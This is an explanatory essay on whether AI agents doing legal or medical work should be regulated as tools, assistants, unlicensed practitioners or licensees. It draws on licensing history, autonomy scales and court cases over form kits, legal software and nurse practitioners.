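# Should AI agents be regulated as tools, assistants or unlicensed practitioners?

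## What a professional license does and what an AI agent changes

A professional license is legal permission to do work that is otherwise illegal, such as practicing medicine or law in the United States. Licensing rules are written for human practitioners, who can take an exam, swear an oath and lose the right to practice.

AI agents fit that assumption badly. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions, such as filing a form or sending an order, as well as answering questions. Agents now draft court papers, advise patients and, in a few pilot programs, issue prescriptions. A regulator could treat an agent as a product, as somebody's assistant, as an unlicensed practitioner or as a candidate for its own license. That choice largely determines who is responsible when the work goes wrong.

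### The jobs a license does

A license does several jobs. It screens people before they start practicing. Eliot (2020), in *Authorized and Unauthorized Practices of Law*, quotes the American Bar Association, the profession's national body, on the usual requirements for American lawyers: a college degree, three years of law school, a bar exam of two or three days, tests on ethics, and a committee's review of the applicant's character. A license also reserves tasks for the people who hold it. Lawyers and regulators call the tasks a license covers its scope of practice.

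Licensing laws also protect professional titles, separately from restricting who may do the work. Under Minnesota's medical practice law, people who advertise that they are authorized to practice medicine are practicing it, even before they treat anyone. Doing so without a license is a gross misdemeanor.

A license's other functions begin once the professional has a client. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott et al., 2026) lists what comes with a law license: duties of competence, loyalty, confidentiality and communication, rules for handling clients' money, and the privilege that protects what a client tells a lawyer. A disciplinary system enforces these duties and can suspend the license or order restitution. The client can also sue for malpractice.

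None of this applies when a nonlawyer gives the same advice. As Escher and colleagues explain, a nonlawyer generally isn't liable for legal malpractice, because that claim requires a lawyer-client relationship. So the same mistake can leave a client with fewer remedies when the adviser had no license. States address this gap with fines, jail terms and court orders against the unauthorized practice of law, or UPL. The official comment to Texas's *Rule 5.05 Unauthorized Practice of Law* gives the standard reason, which is that people need protection from untrained or dishonest advisers who aren't subject to professional discipline.

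A license screens practitioners and disciplines them. Screening is fairly easy to apply to an AI agent, at least in form. Researchers announced in 2023 that a chatbot could pass the bar exam, though Escher and colleagues regard the exam as a poor stand-in for serving a client competently. Discipline is much harder to apply because an AI agent has no livelihood to lose and no savings to pay damages from, so any sanction has to fall on a person or company behind it.

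### Practice, information and advice

Medical statutes mostly define practice by listing acts. *N.Y. Education Law Section 6521* defines practicing medicine as diagnosing or treating a person's disease, injury or other physical condition, operating on it, or prescribing for it. New Hampshire's *Section 329:1* has nearly the same list but applies it to "any person" who does these things. Minnesota's law covers diagnosis and treatment by any "devices, or instrumentalities." Both phrases are relevant to whether such statutes can cover software.

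Definitions of legal practice turn on a kind of judgment. The Nebraska Judicial Branch, in *§ 3-1001. General definition*, defines the practice of law as applying legal principles and judgment to another person's circumstances or objectives, where doing so requires the knowledge, judgment and skill of a trained lawyer. Its examples are:

- advising people on their legal rights for direct or indirect compensation, where they trust or rely on the adviser;
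- choosing, drafting or completing legal documents for them;
- representing them in court or in similar formal proceedings;
- negotiating their legal rights;
- claiming to be entitled to do any of this.

The definition covers only work for *another* person, and people may conduct their own cases without a license. Courts call people who do this self-represented, or pro se, litigants.

Defining legal work as work that takes a lawyer to do is somewhat circular. A 1935 Rhode Island statute was more openly circular, reserving for lawyers any act done for another person that was "usually done by attorneys at law." Eliot makes the same complaint about modern definitions, arguing that they let the profession avoid spelling out what legal advice is.

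In practice, the line is between legal information and legal advice. Anyone may give information, which states the law in general, but most states let only lawyers give advice, which applies the law to one person's facts. According to Nevada Lawyer (2012), the state bar's magazine, a non-lawyer may sell blank forms or type up forms that a customer has filled in, but may not use professional judgment to fit the law to that customer's needs. Nevada's supreme court has declined to draw a bright line and decides case by case. American courts spent decades hearing lawsuits over legal forms that fell between information and advice.

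A comparison by Escher and colleagues shows how easily a chatbot can move from giving legal information to giving legal advice. In their example, a worker shouts "I resign, effective immediately" at a manager, walks out, and wants to know whether that counts as resigning. The 2023 model GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only information, in the form of a disclaimer and a general remark about what resigning usually implies. GPT-5.5 Pro, in 2026, assumed that the worker was in California and concluded that the employer may very likely treat the outburst as an immediate resignation. This second answer looks a good deal like advice. It is also more useful, which is a large part of why it is hard to decide how to regulate AI agents.

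Medical statutes do not use this pair of terms, but the word "diagnosing" seems to make a similar distinction. A general article on diabetes does not diagnose anyone, but telling one reader what their symptoms mean might count as diagnosing.

### How lawyers came to hold a monopoly

The wide reach of these rules is fairly recent. *Lobbying and Litigating Against "Legal Bootleggers"* (Rigertas, 2009) reports that regulation in the American colonies concerned who could appear in court, and that nobody seems to have worried about legal advice or paperwork outside court. The colonists worried about lawyers themselves. Connecticut once capped the number of lawyers at eleven, though it dropped the cap fifteen months later.

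After independence, several states went further and opened the profession to almost anyone. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites New Hampshire's 1842 law, which entitled citizens aged 21 or over to become attorneys. Applicants had to show good moral character and take an oath, but no one tested their knowledge. Litigants could also choose any citizen of good character, instead of an attorney, to represent them in court. Maine copied the arrangement a year later (Maine State Legislature, *Acts and Resolves*). Indiana's 1851 constitution gave a similar right to every voter of good moral character, which excluded women because they could not vote.

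Indiana's clause lasted some eighty years. Dillin's *The Origin and Development of the Indiana Bar Examination* describes how the state bar association, founded in 1896 and led by former president Benjamin Harrison, made repeal a main aim. In 1900 voters favored repeal by 240,031 to 144,072, but it failed because the state's courts required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, and about 656,000 people had voted for governor. Three more attempts met the same obstacle. The state's supreme court began examining applicants in 1931 anyway, with fifty essay questions over two days. In 1935 it reinterpreted the majority rule so that the last of those votes counted as a repeal. In New Hampshire, the General Court's *Section 311:2* keeps most of the 1842 sentence and adds the words "suitable qualifications."

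Other states had restricted practice all along. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), which Kalish describes, the Illinois Supreme Court refused to accept a court paper because an unlicensed agent had signed it for a litigant, and justified the rule as protection from the mistakes of "pretenders." New York's 1898 statute barred nonlawyers from arguing in the state's main courts, but Green (2023) points out that a nonlawyer could still appear in a municipal court in Buffalo, though not in New York City.

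By then the bar's main rivals were companies. Title companies drafted deeds and trust companies prepared wills. New York banned corporations from practicing law in 1909, and Illinois followed in 1917. Automobile clubs lasted longer. Engstrom and Stone's *Auto Clubs and the Lost Origins of the Access-to-Justice Crisis* counts 1,100 of them in the early 1900s, with teams of lawyers who defended members free of charge. It reports that local bar associations turned against them during the Great Depression. Divided loyalty is a better objection to the clubs than incompetence, which can hardly have been the complaint when lawyers did the work. A lawyer on a company's payroll may favor the company over the client.

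Criminal law played little part in enforcing the licensing of lawyers. Sanders, in *Procedures for the Punishment or Suppression of Unauthorized Practice of Law*, found that 39 states made unlicensed practice a misdemeanor, but he found only 18 appellate decisions under those statutes between 1887 and 1937, and the defendant won 10 of them. A president of the California bar reported that he had yet to find a district attorney who thought a jury would convict. So the bar changed its methods. In the 1920s, Rigertas writes, it had asked legislatures to define the practice of law, but few did. In the 1930s, as lawyers' incomes fell, it filed hundreds of lawsuits against individuals and corporations. It argued that only courts could define legal practice, and the courts largely agreed.

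People still dispute the motive for restricting legal practice to lawyers. The Institute for Justice's *How Lawyers Gained a Monopoly on the Practice of Law*, a timeline from an advocacy group that opposes these rules, attributes them entirely to self-interest and reports scant evidence that the public had been harmed. Rigertas is more careful, but she also notes that the timing closely matched lawyers' economic troubles. Rules adopted out of self-interest could still protect the public. Whatever the motive, law and medicine are now governed differently. Legislatures control medicine and have created tiers of licensed workers below the doctor, such as nurse practitioners and physician's assistants. In law, most state courts claim the power to decide what counts as practice, and with few exceptions only lawyers may do it. A legislature that wanted to open legal work to AI agents might therefore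 find that the decision belonged to its state's supreme court.

### From answering to acting

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an AI agent as a software system, built around one or more AI models, that operates in an environment and takes actions within it. They define autonomy as how far the agent's designers let it run without the user's involvement. They treat this as a design decision, separate from how capable the system is, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

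The scale proposed by Feng and colleagues has five levels, named for the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an *operator* who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work. A *consultant* gives feedback while the agent leads. An *approver* steps in only when the agent gets stuck, and an *observer* watches. They consider the lowest level well suited to high-stakes expert work, where a lack of user involvement can raise accountability problems. The labels need some care because *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes another scale on which the "consultant" is the AI.

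For licensed work a shorter scale will do, built on who looks at the output before it has any effect.

| What the AI agent does | Example in law | Example in medicine | Last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | Explains how long a tenant has to respond to an eviction notice | Explains what a rash might be | The person who asked |
| Drafts a document | Writes the tenant's response | Writes a prescription for approval | Whoever signs it |
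| Acts without review | Files the response | Sends the prescription to a pharmacy | Nobody |

The middle row covers two different situations. If a lawyer signs the tenant's response, someone trained to spot a missed defense has had the chance to do so. If the tenant signs it, the last person to check it is someone who turned to the AI agent because they lacked that training. Feng and colleagues' scale does not separate these cases because it treats whoever makes the request as the user.

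Licensing law can apply before an AI agent starts to act alone. An answer in the top row can already be legal advice if it applies the law to the tenant's own lease, and drafting a document for another person is on Nebraska's list regardless of who signs it. Giving the agent more autonomy mainly removes chances to catch an error.

### Who can answer for an error

Suppose the AI agent gets the tenant's deadline wrong and the tenant loses the apartment. Up to four parties may be held responsible: the developer that built the AI system, the deployer that offers it to the public (perhaps through a housing-advice website), the supervising professional who reviewed the work, if there is one, and the user who relied on it. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The injured party may also be someone other than the user. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a pending case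 in Illinois, an insurer is suing over court papers that its opponent allegedly produced with ChatGPT.

Several kinds of liability could apply. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. Malpractice is a professional's failure to meet the profession's standard of care, for which the client or patient can sue. Product liability makes a maker or seller responsible for harm from a defective product. Vicarious liability makes one party responsible for the wrongs of another who acts on its behalf, such as an employee acting for an employer. Penalties for unauthorized practice apply to anyone who does the work without authorization, even if the work was good.

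There are four competing positions on how to fit AI agents into this scheme. A state could combine them, for instance by requiring supervision for court filings and applying only product law to simple answers.

- On the *tool view*, an AI agent is a product, and its user and its maker answer for it under ordinary law.
- On the *assistant view*, it is a helper whose work a responsible person or firm must supervise and answer for.
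- On the *unlicensed-practitioner view*, a company whose AI agent does reserved work breaks the licensing laws just as an unlicensed person would.
- On the *own-license view*, a regulator should examine the AI agent, or the firm running it, and authorize it to do defined professional work.

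## Lawsuits over legal forms, from printed kits to online software

A printed legal form with instructions is general information, but the person who fills it in ends up with their own will or divorce petition. In the 1960s and 1970s, bar associations sued people who sold such forms to the public. The same arguments recurred when software began filling in the blanks.

### A book, a typist and a divorce kit

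In 1965, Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, compiled a book called *How to Avoid Probate!* Probate is the court process for settling a dead person's estate. The book had about 55 pages of text and 310 pages of trusts, wills and deeds, perforated for readers to tear out. Each form came with instructions, and Dacey assured readers that the forms were legally correct. The book sold about 600,000 copies.

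The New York County Lawyers' Association took Dacey to court. A trial judge held him in criminal contempt for practicing law, fined him $250 and issued an injunction against him, his publisher and two booksellers. In *New York Cnty. Lawyers' Ass'n v. Dacey* (1967), New York's Appellate Division mostly agreed. Justice Eager, writing for the majority, reasoned that copying out a form is clerical work, but choosing the right form and explaining how to complete it is a lawyer's job. He thought it didn't matter that Dacey never met his readers, because they bought the book believing they were getting an expert's counsel. A Connecticut court had already stopped Dacey from preparing trusts and wills for customers in person, and Eager thought it would be senseless to let him sell the same advice to the public in a book.

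One judge, Stevens, dissented in *New York County Lawyers' Ass'n v. Dacey*, writing that the essence of legal practice is advising "a particular person in a particular situation." He argued that a law professor's lecture isn't legal practice, even if a student later acts on it. In Connecticut, Dacey had fitted documents to each customer's needs and earned a 6% commission on the mutual fund shares he sold them, but he had no such relationship with someone who bought his book. Stevens also pointed out that nobody had produced evidence that the book had misled anyone, and that the criminal law already covered false advertising. New York's highest court reversed the decision the same year and adopted his dissent.

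Courts in other states adopted Stevens's distinction, and Eager's argument about scale did not prevail. But both judges were considering a product that gave every buyer the same text, whereas a chatbot can reach as many people as a bestseller and answer each of them about their own situation.

Florida was stricter than New York at first. In 1973 and 1974, its supreme court allowed people to sell blank legal forms but not instructions for using them. The court reconsidered when the state bar took action against Marilyn Brumbaugh, who advertised "Marilyn's Secretarial Service" in local newspapers and charged $50 to type the papers for an uncontested divorce. She had helped several hundred customers in two years. She kept four sets of divorce papers and chose one after asking each customer whether custody, child support or alimony was involved. She also told customers where to file the papers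 and what testimony the judge would need. No customer had complained or mistaken her for a lawyer.

In *Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (1978), the Supreme Court of Florida allowed Brumbaugh to sell forms and general printed instructions, and to type up a customer's form if she copied only what the customer had given her in writing. The court barred her from asking or answering questions about which form to use, how to fill it in or where to file it, and from correcting a customer's errors and omissions.

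The court ruled this way because it assumed that most people would rely less on a printed kit than on a person who seems to have expertise, and because it found that Brumbaugh's customers had relied on her to prepare their papers properly. The ruling protects customers from a typist who gives bad advice, but it also stops a competent typist from giving useful help. If a customer forgot to list a child, Brumbaugh apparently had to type the form as written.

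A year later, in *The Florida Bar v. Furman*, the same court ruled against Rosemary Furman, who prepared divorce papers for no more than $50. The court again noted that the bar did not claim that any customer had been harmed. The copying rule is still in force. Under The Florida Bar's (2026) published rules, a nonlawyer may copy information given in writing onto forms that the court has not approved. Since 1987, Florida has also allowed limited spoken help with forms that the court has approved.

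In *In Re Thompson* (1978), the Supreme Court of Missouri considered divorce kits that an Oregon company sold through franchisees in St. Louis and Kansas City. The kits contained forms for an uncontested divorce, directions for filling them in, and a guide to what to file, where and in what order. The court allowed the kits as long as the sellers gave no personal advice about legal remedies or their consequences. It followed decisions from New York, Florida, Michigan and Oregon rather than a 1969 Texas decision that had treated the sale of will forms as unauthorized practice. The Texas court had reasoned that such forms mislead people into thinking that every will can be standardized.

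The Missouri court also warned that the sellers might be liable to customers harmed by negligence in their kits. This position is close to the view of AI agents as tools.

### Quicken Family Lawyer

The kit cases left one arrangement unsettled. What if the product itself asked the questions that Brumbaugh had asked?

Parsons Technology, an Iowa company, sold a program called Quicken Family Lawyer. CaseBriefsCo's *Unauthorized Practice Of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, a study aid for law students, summarizes the facts of the lawsuit over it. The program offered more than 100 forms, including employment agreements, leases and seven kinds of will. Parsons promised on the package that the program would "interview you in a logical order, tailoring documents to your situation." A disclaimer warned that the program could not give specific information for the user's exact situation.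 The disclaimer was not on the package. It appeared the first time a user started the program, and after that it was available only through the help menu.

Texas's Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee, then made up of six lawyers and three laypeople appointed by the state's supreme court, sued to stop the sales. Parsons argued, much as Stevens had, that practicing law requires more personal contact than a publisher has with a customer. In January 1999 a federal judge in Dallas, Barefoot Sanders, ruled for the committee. According to Casebriefs's summary, he found that even advising someone whether to file a form takes legal skill, and that the program fell within what Texas courts had already treated as unauthorized practice. He also rejected a free speech defense because the Texas statute was meant to stop unlicensed practice, not to suppress speech, and he barred Parsons from selling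 the program in Texas.

The ruling was unpopular. Government Technology's *Lassoing Legal Software* reports that the committee would not say who had complained and could not produce a customer the program had hurt. Mark Ticer, a Dallas lawyer on the committee, said the committee was only following state precedent and called the program "legal advice clothed in the robes of simplicity by nonlawyers." Nolo Press, a self-help law publisher that the committee was also investigating, filed its own suit with two library associations. One law librarian argued that if the program might mislead people, there must be a way to warn them without banning it.

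Within months, the Texas legislature amended the definition of practicing law to exclude the creation and sale of computer software and similar products, as long as they state "clearly and conspicuously" that they are not a substitute for an attorney's advice. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, canceled the injunction in June 1999 because the law had changed (*Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc.*). It did not say whether Sanders had read the old law correctly.

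The Texas exemption requires very little of a software company. Parsons already had a disclaimer and mostly needed to make it easier to see. The condition the court quoted doesn't cover the quality of the forms or who pays if a will is invalid.

### A program that filed for bankruptcy

Federal bankruptcy law regulates nonlawyers who prepare court papers for pay, whom it calls bankruptcy petition preparers. They don't need a license, but they must sign the papers they prepare, give their name, address and Social Security number, and disclose their fee. They may not use words such as "legal" in their advertising. Courts have limited them to typing, and in 2005 Congress expressly barred them from giving legal advice. These rules work somewhat like Florida's copying rule, except that each document must also name a preparer whom a court can hold responsible.

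Henry Ihejirika, who was not a lawyer, ran a website that sold access to a program called the Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine. The site described the program as an expert system that "knows the law." It also advertised a "Bankruptcy Vault" of loopholes and "stealth techniques," such as ways to hide a bankruptcy from credit bureaus.

Jayson Reynoso paid $219 in January 2002 for 60 days of access to the program. He typed in his debts, income and assets, and it produced a complete set of bankruptcy forms. It also chose his exemptions, the rules that let a bankrupt person keep some property, and cited a section of California law that Reynoso testified he had not entered.

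The program printed "Not Applicable" where the form asked for the preparer's signature. It added a declaration that Reynoso had prepared the bankruptcy petition himself and that nobody had given him legal advice. The document carried a warning that he was signing under penalty of perjury. The trustee, the official handling his case, noticed errors in the petition, asked about them and learned of the program, so Reynoso had to explain the false declaration as well as the errors.

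In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Ihejirika's business was a petition preparer. The program reworded customers' answers and determined where they went on the form, rather than simply copying them in. The court saw no important difference between this and a person doing the same work, even though the customer pressed the print button.

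The court also found unauthorized practice under California law, based on a combination of features. The site claimed legal expertise, and the program placed information in particular schedules, chose exemptions and supplied legal citations. The judges called the result "personalized—albeit automated—counsel." A lower court had fined the business for nine violations in each customer's case, ordered it to refund a year's fees to customers in that court's district, and permanently barred it from preparing petitions there.

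The judges limited their decision in a footnote, expressing no view on whether "software alone" could practice law. It is unclear how much this leaves open, because they mentioned no employee who worked on Reynoso's papers. Apart from the software, the case mainly involved the marketing and the Vault. A company that sold the same program as a plain form-filler could try to argue that its case was different, but it would still have to explain who chose the exemptions.

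### LegalZoom in Missouri

LegalZoom, founded in 1999, sold legal documents over the internet to a much larger public and drew lawsuits in several states. The most detailed ruling came in *Janson et al v. LegalZoom.com, Inc* (2011), where the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri described the service step by step:

1. The customer chose a document and answered an online questionnaire that skipped irrelevant questions. Someone making a will who had no children saw no further questions about children.
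2. A LegalZoom employee checked the answers for spelling, completeness and consistency, and contacted the customer about any factual error.
3. The software inserted the answers into a template and removed the sections that did not apply. Lawyers licensed outside Missouri had written the standard language.
4. An employee corrected page breaks and other formatting, printed the document and mailed it for the customer to sign.

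Customers did not see the document until it arrived. Employees were told not to give legal advice and could lose their jobs for doing so, but the website sometimes offered a hint about how to answer. For example, when the questionnaire for a will asked whether to protect the customer's personal representative from liability, the screen showed that most people had answered yes.

Todd Janson paid LegalZoom $121.95 for a will, and two other plaintiffs paid it $249 for papers to set up a remodeling company. The three sued on behalf of all the company's Missouri customers since December 2004, arguing that LegalZoom had no right to charge for the work. They did not claim that any document was flawed. Missouri law lets customers of an unlicensed practitioner recover three times what they paid.

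LegalZoom compared itself to the divorce kit that Missouri had allowed in 1978. It argued in its brief that the customer creates the document when decision-tree software puts the customer's answers into a form. Judge Nanette Laughrey disagreed, writing that buyers of a kit know they are responsible for getting the form right, but LegalZoom had promised to do that for its customers. In one advertisement, LegalZoom told viewers that after they answered a few questions, "LegalZoom takes over." She concluded that LegalZoom's website sold a service, whereas a kit is a product.

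The fee mattered because of older Missouri cases. In 1952 the state's supreme court had let real estate brokers fill in standard forms as part of a sale, but only if they did not charge separately for it. The court later applied the ban on separate fees to escrow companies and a bank. LegalZoom's business was providing documents for a fee.

Laughrey's treatment of LegalZoom's employees is harder to defend. She wrote that the service went beyond self-help because of the people involved, and she listed the employees who checked spelling, fixed formatting and answered the phone. She relied on the Florida court's objection to Brumbaugh's correcting errors. But checking a document for mistakes protects the customer, and on this reasoning alone, LegalZoom could have reduced its legal risk by checking less. Laughrey's broader argument would have applied even then. A person had to program the software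 with Missouri law, and she saw little difference between that and a lawyer interviewing a client and then drafting the document. That argument fits a modern AI model less well than a program whose branches were all written by hand, because nobody wrote out the model's answers in advance.

Adams Drafting's *LegalZoom and the Slippery Slope of Unauthorized-Practice-of-Law Analysis* criticizes the distinction between the kit and the website. It argues that LegalZoom's customers also selected the provisions that applied to them when they answered the questions. This argument has some merit, since a customer who says she has no children has in effect struck out the clause about them. But she could not see the clause being removed, or read the remaining text, before she paid.

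LegalZoom also lost its argument that the licensing law violated free speech. The judge treated preparing documents as conduct and noted that LegalZoom could still sell blank forms and general instructions. The company won on patent and trademark applications, because federal law governs who may practice before the federal patent office and a state cannot add its own requirements.

Laughrey decided only that a reasonable jury could find that LegalZoom had engaged in unauthorized practice, and she sent the case toward trial. The two sides settled that month. According to Shipman (2019), in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Claims Against LegalZoom*, the company agreed to compensate customers and change some of its practices, and no jury decided the question. The decision is often described as stronger than it was. For example, McClure (2017), in *LegalZoom and Online Legal Service Providers*,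 lists Missouri as a state where LegalZoom was engaged in unauthorized practice.

### Settlements and new statutes

South Carolina reached the opposite result in *Medlock v. LegalZoom*. A judge serving as a referee found that the service was not the practice of law, and in 2014 the state's supreme court approved that finding along with a settlement. This is the clearest American decision in favor of interactive form software, but both sides had asked the court to approve the settlement. McClure notes that Ohio declined to rule on LegalZoom.

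LegalZoom and the North Carolina State Bar took twelve years to reach a settlement. Shipman traces the dispute to 2003, when the bar looked into LegalZoom and took no action. The bar reopened the matter in 2007, told the company to stop in 2008 and refused to register its prepaid legal plans. LegalZoom kept operating and sued in 2011. It claimed two exceptions to the licensing rules, one for products that help people represent themselves and one for scriveners, who only write down what another person says. The bar answered that the branching questionnaire involved legal judgment, much like a lawyer's choice of follow-up questions for a client. In 2014 the court said it needed more facts to decide.

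An unrelated case about teeth whitening then changed the bar's legal position. North Carolina's dental board had ordered people who weren't dentists to stop offering the service, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the board of breaking antitrust law. States are normally immune from antitrust suits, but in 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a licensing board run by members of the profession shares that immunity only if the state actively supervises it. LegalZoom promptly filed an antitrust suit against the State Bar, and they settled that October.

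In *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. N.C. State Bar* (2015), the North Carolina Business Court recorded the terms of the agreement. LegalZoom could keep offering its software if customers could see either the blank template or the finished document before buying, and if a North Carolina lawyer had reviewed each template. The conditions would last two years or until the legislature changed the definition of practicing law, whichever came first. Letting customers see the document dealt with one of the problems in Missouri. The company doesn't seem to have given up much, since LegalZoom (2015) announced that the agreement required no material changes to its business.

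The legislature followed in 2016 with a statute that excludes interactive websites from the definition of practicing law if they meet similar conditions. The FTC and the Justice Department generally supported the bill, expecting lower prices and easier access to legal help, but they wanted customers to be told that the software does not replace a lawyer. NCBarBlog's *NC State Bar-LegalZoom Settlement Sets Stage For Legislative Action* lists protections that the State Bar's president-elect, Mark Merritt, emphasized while the bill was pending, including a requirement that the company keep each reviewing lawyer's name and address and give them to any customer who asks. The final law also forbids the company to disclaim liability or limit the damages a customer can recover.

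North Carolina went well beyond the Texas exemption. Texas relies on a warning, and Shipman doubts that warnings do much good, citing a survey in which over 90% of people said they accept terms of service without reading them. North Carolina also requires a warning, but it adds a licensed reviewer and keeps the company responsible for losses. The reviewer looks only at the blank template, which makes sense when the same answers always produce the same document. But an AI agent that writes a new document for each user has no fixed template to review.

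In 2017 LegalForce, a California intellectual property firm, sued LegalZoom for $60 million. It complained that LegalZoom could avoid costs that law firms must bear, such as malpractice insurance and checks for conflicts of interest. It also asked the court to give firms like itself the same freedom to sell forms and have nonlawyer assistants help buyers with them. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration because LegalForce had accepted LegalZoom's arbitration clause when it bought the company's services while investigating it.

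### A ticket app and a contract generator

Two high courts ruled on newer services in 2021. The Florida Supreme Court considered TIKD, an app for drivers with traffic tickets. A driver uploaded a photo of the ticket and paid TIKD a fixed price. TIKD hired an independent Florida lawyer to fight the ticket and paid any fine if the lawyer lost.

In *Florida Bar v. TIKD*, licensed lawyers did all of the legal work in court, but the justices decided four to three that the company was practicing law without a license. The majority objected that TIKD sold lawyers' services to the public without being a law firm. They reasoned that a business outside the court's discipline might put its own interests ahead of the driver's. Automobile clubs had faced much the same objection in the 1930s. The dissenters thought that TIKD handled the business side and left the legal work to the lawyers.

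A month earlier, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled for the publisher Wolters Kluwer in a case over its contract generator, Smartlaw. Users answered multiple-choice questions, and the software assembled a contract from standard blocks of text. The Hamburg bar association had sued, and a court in Cologne banned the service in 2019, but an appeals court lifted most of that ban.

The German statute restricts work on another person's specific affairs when that work requires a legal examination of the individual case. The judges found that Wolters Kluwer had written its text blocks in advance for typical situations and was not working on any particular user's affairs. They compared the generator to a book of forms and added that users would not expect anyone to examine their individual case.

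Smartlaw and the LegalZoom website in Missouri worked in much the same way, but the American judge compared the software to a lawyer interviewing a client, while the German judges compared it to a book. The book comparison is weaker for an AI agent that reads a user's own lease and drafts a reply to it.

### What moved the courts

| Service | Who picked the form or clause | Who handled the individual customer's papers | Result |
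|---|---|---|---|
| Dacey's book | The reader | Nobody | Allowed |
| Brumbaugh's typing service | Brumbaugh | Brumbaugh | Forms and copying allowed, personal help forbidden |
| Missouri divorce kit | The buyer | Nobody | Allowed |
| Quicken Family Lawyer | The software | Nobody | Forbidden, then legalized by statute |
| Ziinet | The software | Nobody, as far as the opinion shows | Forbidden |
| LegalZoom in Missouri | The software | Employees | Left for a jury, then settled |
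| LegalZoom in South Carolina | The software | Employees | Allowed in a settlement |
| LegalZoom in North Carolina | The software | Employees | Settled, then legalized with conditions |
| TIKD | Licensed lawyers | Licensed lawyers | Forbidden |
| Smartlaw | The software | Nobody | Allowed |

Who or what selects the form or clause seems to matter most. Sellers won when customers chose for themselves, but when a typist or program chose for them, American courts usually found that this involved legal judgment. The Ninth Circuit treated the choice of exemptions as an especially clear example. The decisions in South Carolina and Germany are exceptions, and they suggest that a court can also regard the user's answers as the choice and the software as a way of recording it. TIKD differs because the dispute was over who could sell the lawyers' work.

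Courts counted human help against Brumbaugh and, in Missouri, against LegalZoom, but they also ruled against Ziinet, which offered none. A company therefore can't be sure of escaping the licensing laws by taking people out of the process. Using licensed professionals did not protect TIKD either.

Advertising helped courts decide what customers were relying on. It hurt Ziinet and LegalZoom, which had promised expertise or a finished job. But Brumbaugh lost even though she claimed only to be a typist, and the court allowed Dacey's book even though he boasted that its forms were legally correct. A modest description therefore helps only if the service is modest, and the same is true of disclaimers. LegalZoom's advertisements said it wasn't a law firm, but the Missouri judge gave more weight to the ads' other promises.

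All of these sellers charged for their products, so the cases do not show what would have happened to a free service. Payment is part of the legal test in some places. The bankruptcy statute covers only people who prepare papers "for compensation," and the Missouri cases depended on a separate charge for documents. A free chatbot might fall outside such rules even when it gives the same answer as a paid one. That would be strange, because the user could lose just as much by relying on it.

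Evidence of harm played a small part in these cases. Courts mostly judged the kind of work being done and rarely had to ask whether it was done well. Reynoso's petition contained errors, but the bar associations suing Dacey, Brumbaugh and Furman pointed to no injured customers, and neither did the Texas committee. In Missouri the plaintiffs were customers, and they did not say that anything was wrong with their documents.

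Many of the software disputes also ended before a court made a final ruling. LegalZoom settled in Missouri, South Carolina and North Carolina, and its dispute with LegalForce went to arbitration. Texas legislators overrode the Quicken decision before the appeal was heard. The New York County Lawyers' Association, which had sued Dacey, later set up a task force on websites that sell legal documents. The association says the task force considered, among other questions, whether the industry should adopt any further safeguards voluntarily or legislators should require them.

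## How medicine, tax, investment and property valuation classified helpers and software

Bar associations fought legal software mainly with the rule against unauthorized practice. Other fields had more options. American law regulates some medical software as a device, requires companies that manage money by computer to register as investment advisers, and mostly leaves tax software alone. In most of these fields, people without the full credential did part of the work before software did, and how they were treated is a useful comparison.

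### Nurses with standing orders

Nurse practitioners and physician assistants both date from 1965, when the University of Colorado began training nurses to provide more of children's care and Duke University began training former Navy medics to assist doctors. At first, doctors decided which tasks to delegate and were responsible for the results. States later gave both occupations their own training requirements and licenses.

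According to the LSU Law Center, Missouri expected every nurse to work under a doctor's direct supervision until 1975, when the legislature broadened nurses' authority without specifying its limits. The state's courts had to decide what nurses could legally do. The attorney general concluded "reluctantly," in *Opinion No. 32-80* (1980), that nurses still could not diagnose and treat patients under a doctor's general guidance. A second opinion a few months later tacitly overruled the first.

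The dispute reached the Missouri Supreme Court in *Sermchief v. Gonzales* (1983). Two nurses worked for a nonprofit agency that offered family planning and similar care, mainly to people with low incomes. They did breast and pelvic exams, ran tests, and provided contraceptive pills and intrauterine devices. They followed standing orders, which are instructions a doctor writes and signs in advance for a type of case. The orders named specific nurses and differed between them. If a nurse found a sign that a contraceptive might be unsafe, she sent the patient to a doctor.

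The state medical board threatened to take action against the nurses for practicing medicine and against the agency's doctors for helping them. It did not allege that the nurses had injured anyone. The trial judge sided with the board and found that only a medical school graduate could interpret a pelvic exam.

The supreme court reversed. The 1975 law had dropped the requirement of direct supervision and defined nursing with an open-ended list, which suggested to the court that legislators wanted the job to grow. The judges held that a nurse makes only a "nursing diagnosis" when she checks for symptoms a doctor has described in standing orders and gives the treatment prescribed there. She must refer the patient once she reaches the limit of the orders or of her own knowledge. Both sides had asked the court to draw a general line between nursing and medicine, but it declined, predicting that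 such a line would bring an "avalanche" of malpractice suits.

The distinction between the two kinds of diagnosis depends on who made the medical judgment. Here, a doctor had decided in advance which findings mattered and what to do about them. The same reasoning could cover a program whose branches a doctor wrote. It fits an AI agent less well if the agent decides for itself which symptoms are worrying, though a regulator could confine an agent to a protocol, as some AI prescribing pilots do. Because the nurses were licensed and the board did not question their training, the ruling gives little support to a helper with no credential.

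A separate license can also change the standard that applies after a mistake. *The Nurse Practitioner After Sermchief and Fein* (Brent, 1987) pairs the Missouri ruling with a 1985 California case, *Fein v. Permanente Medical Group*. A nurse practitioner had attributed a man's chest pain to a muscle spasm when he was having a heart attack. California's supreme court held that the trial judge should not have told jurors to measure her against a physician, because examining and diagnosing patients is not always a doctor's job. The patient still kept his award against the medical group that employed her, so her license did not relieve her employer of responsibility.

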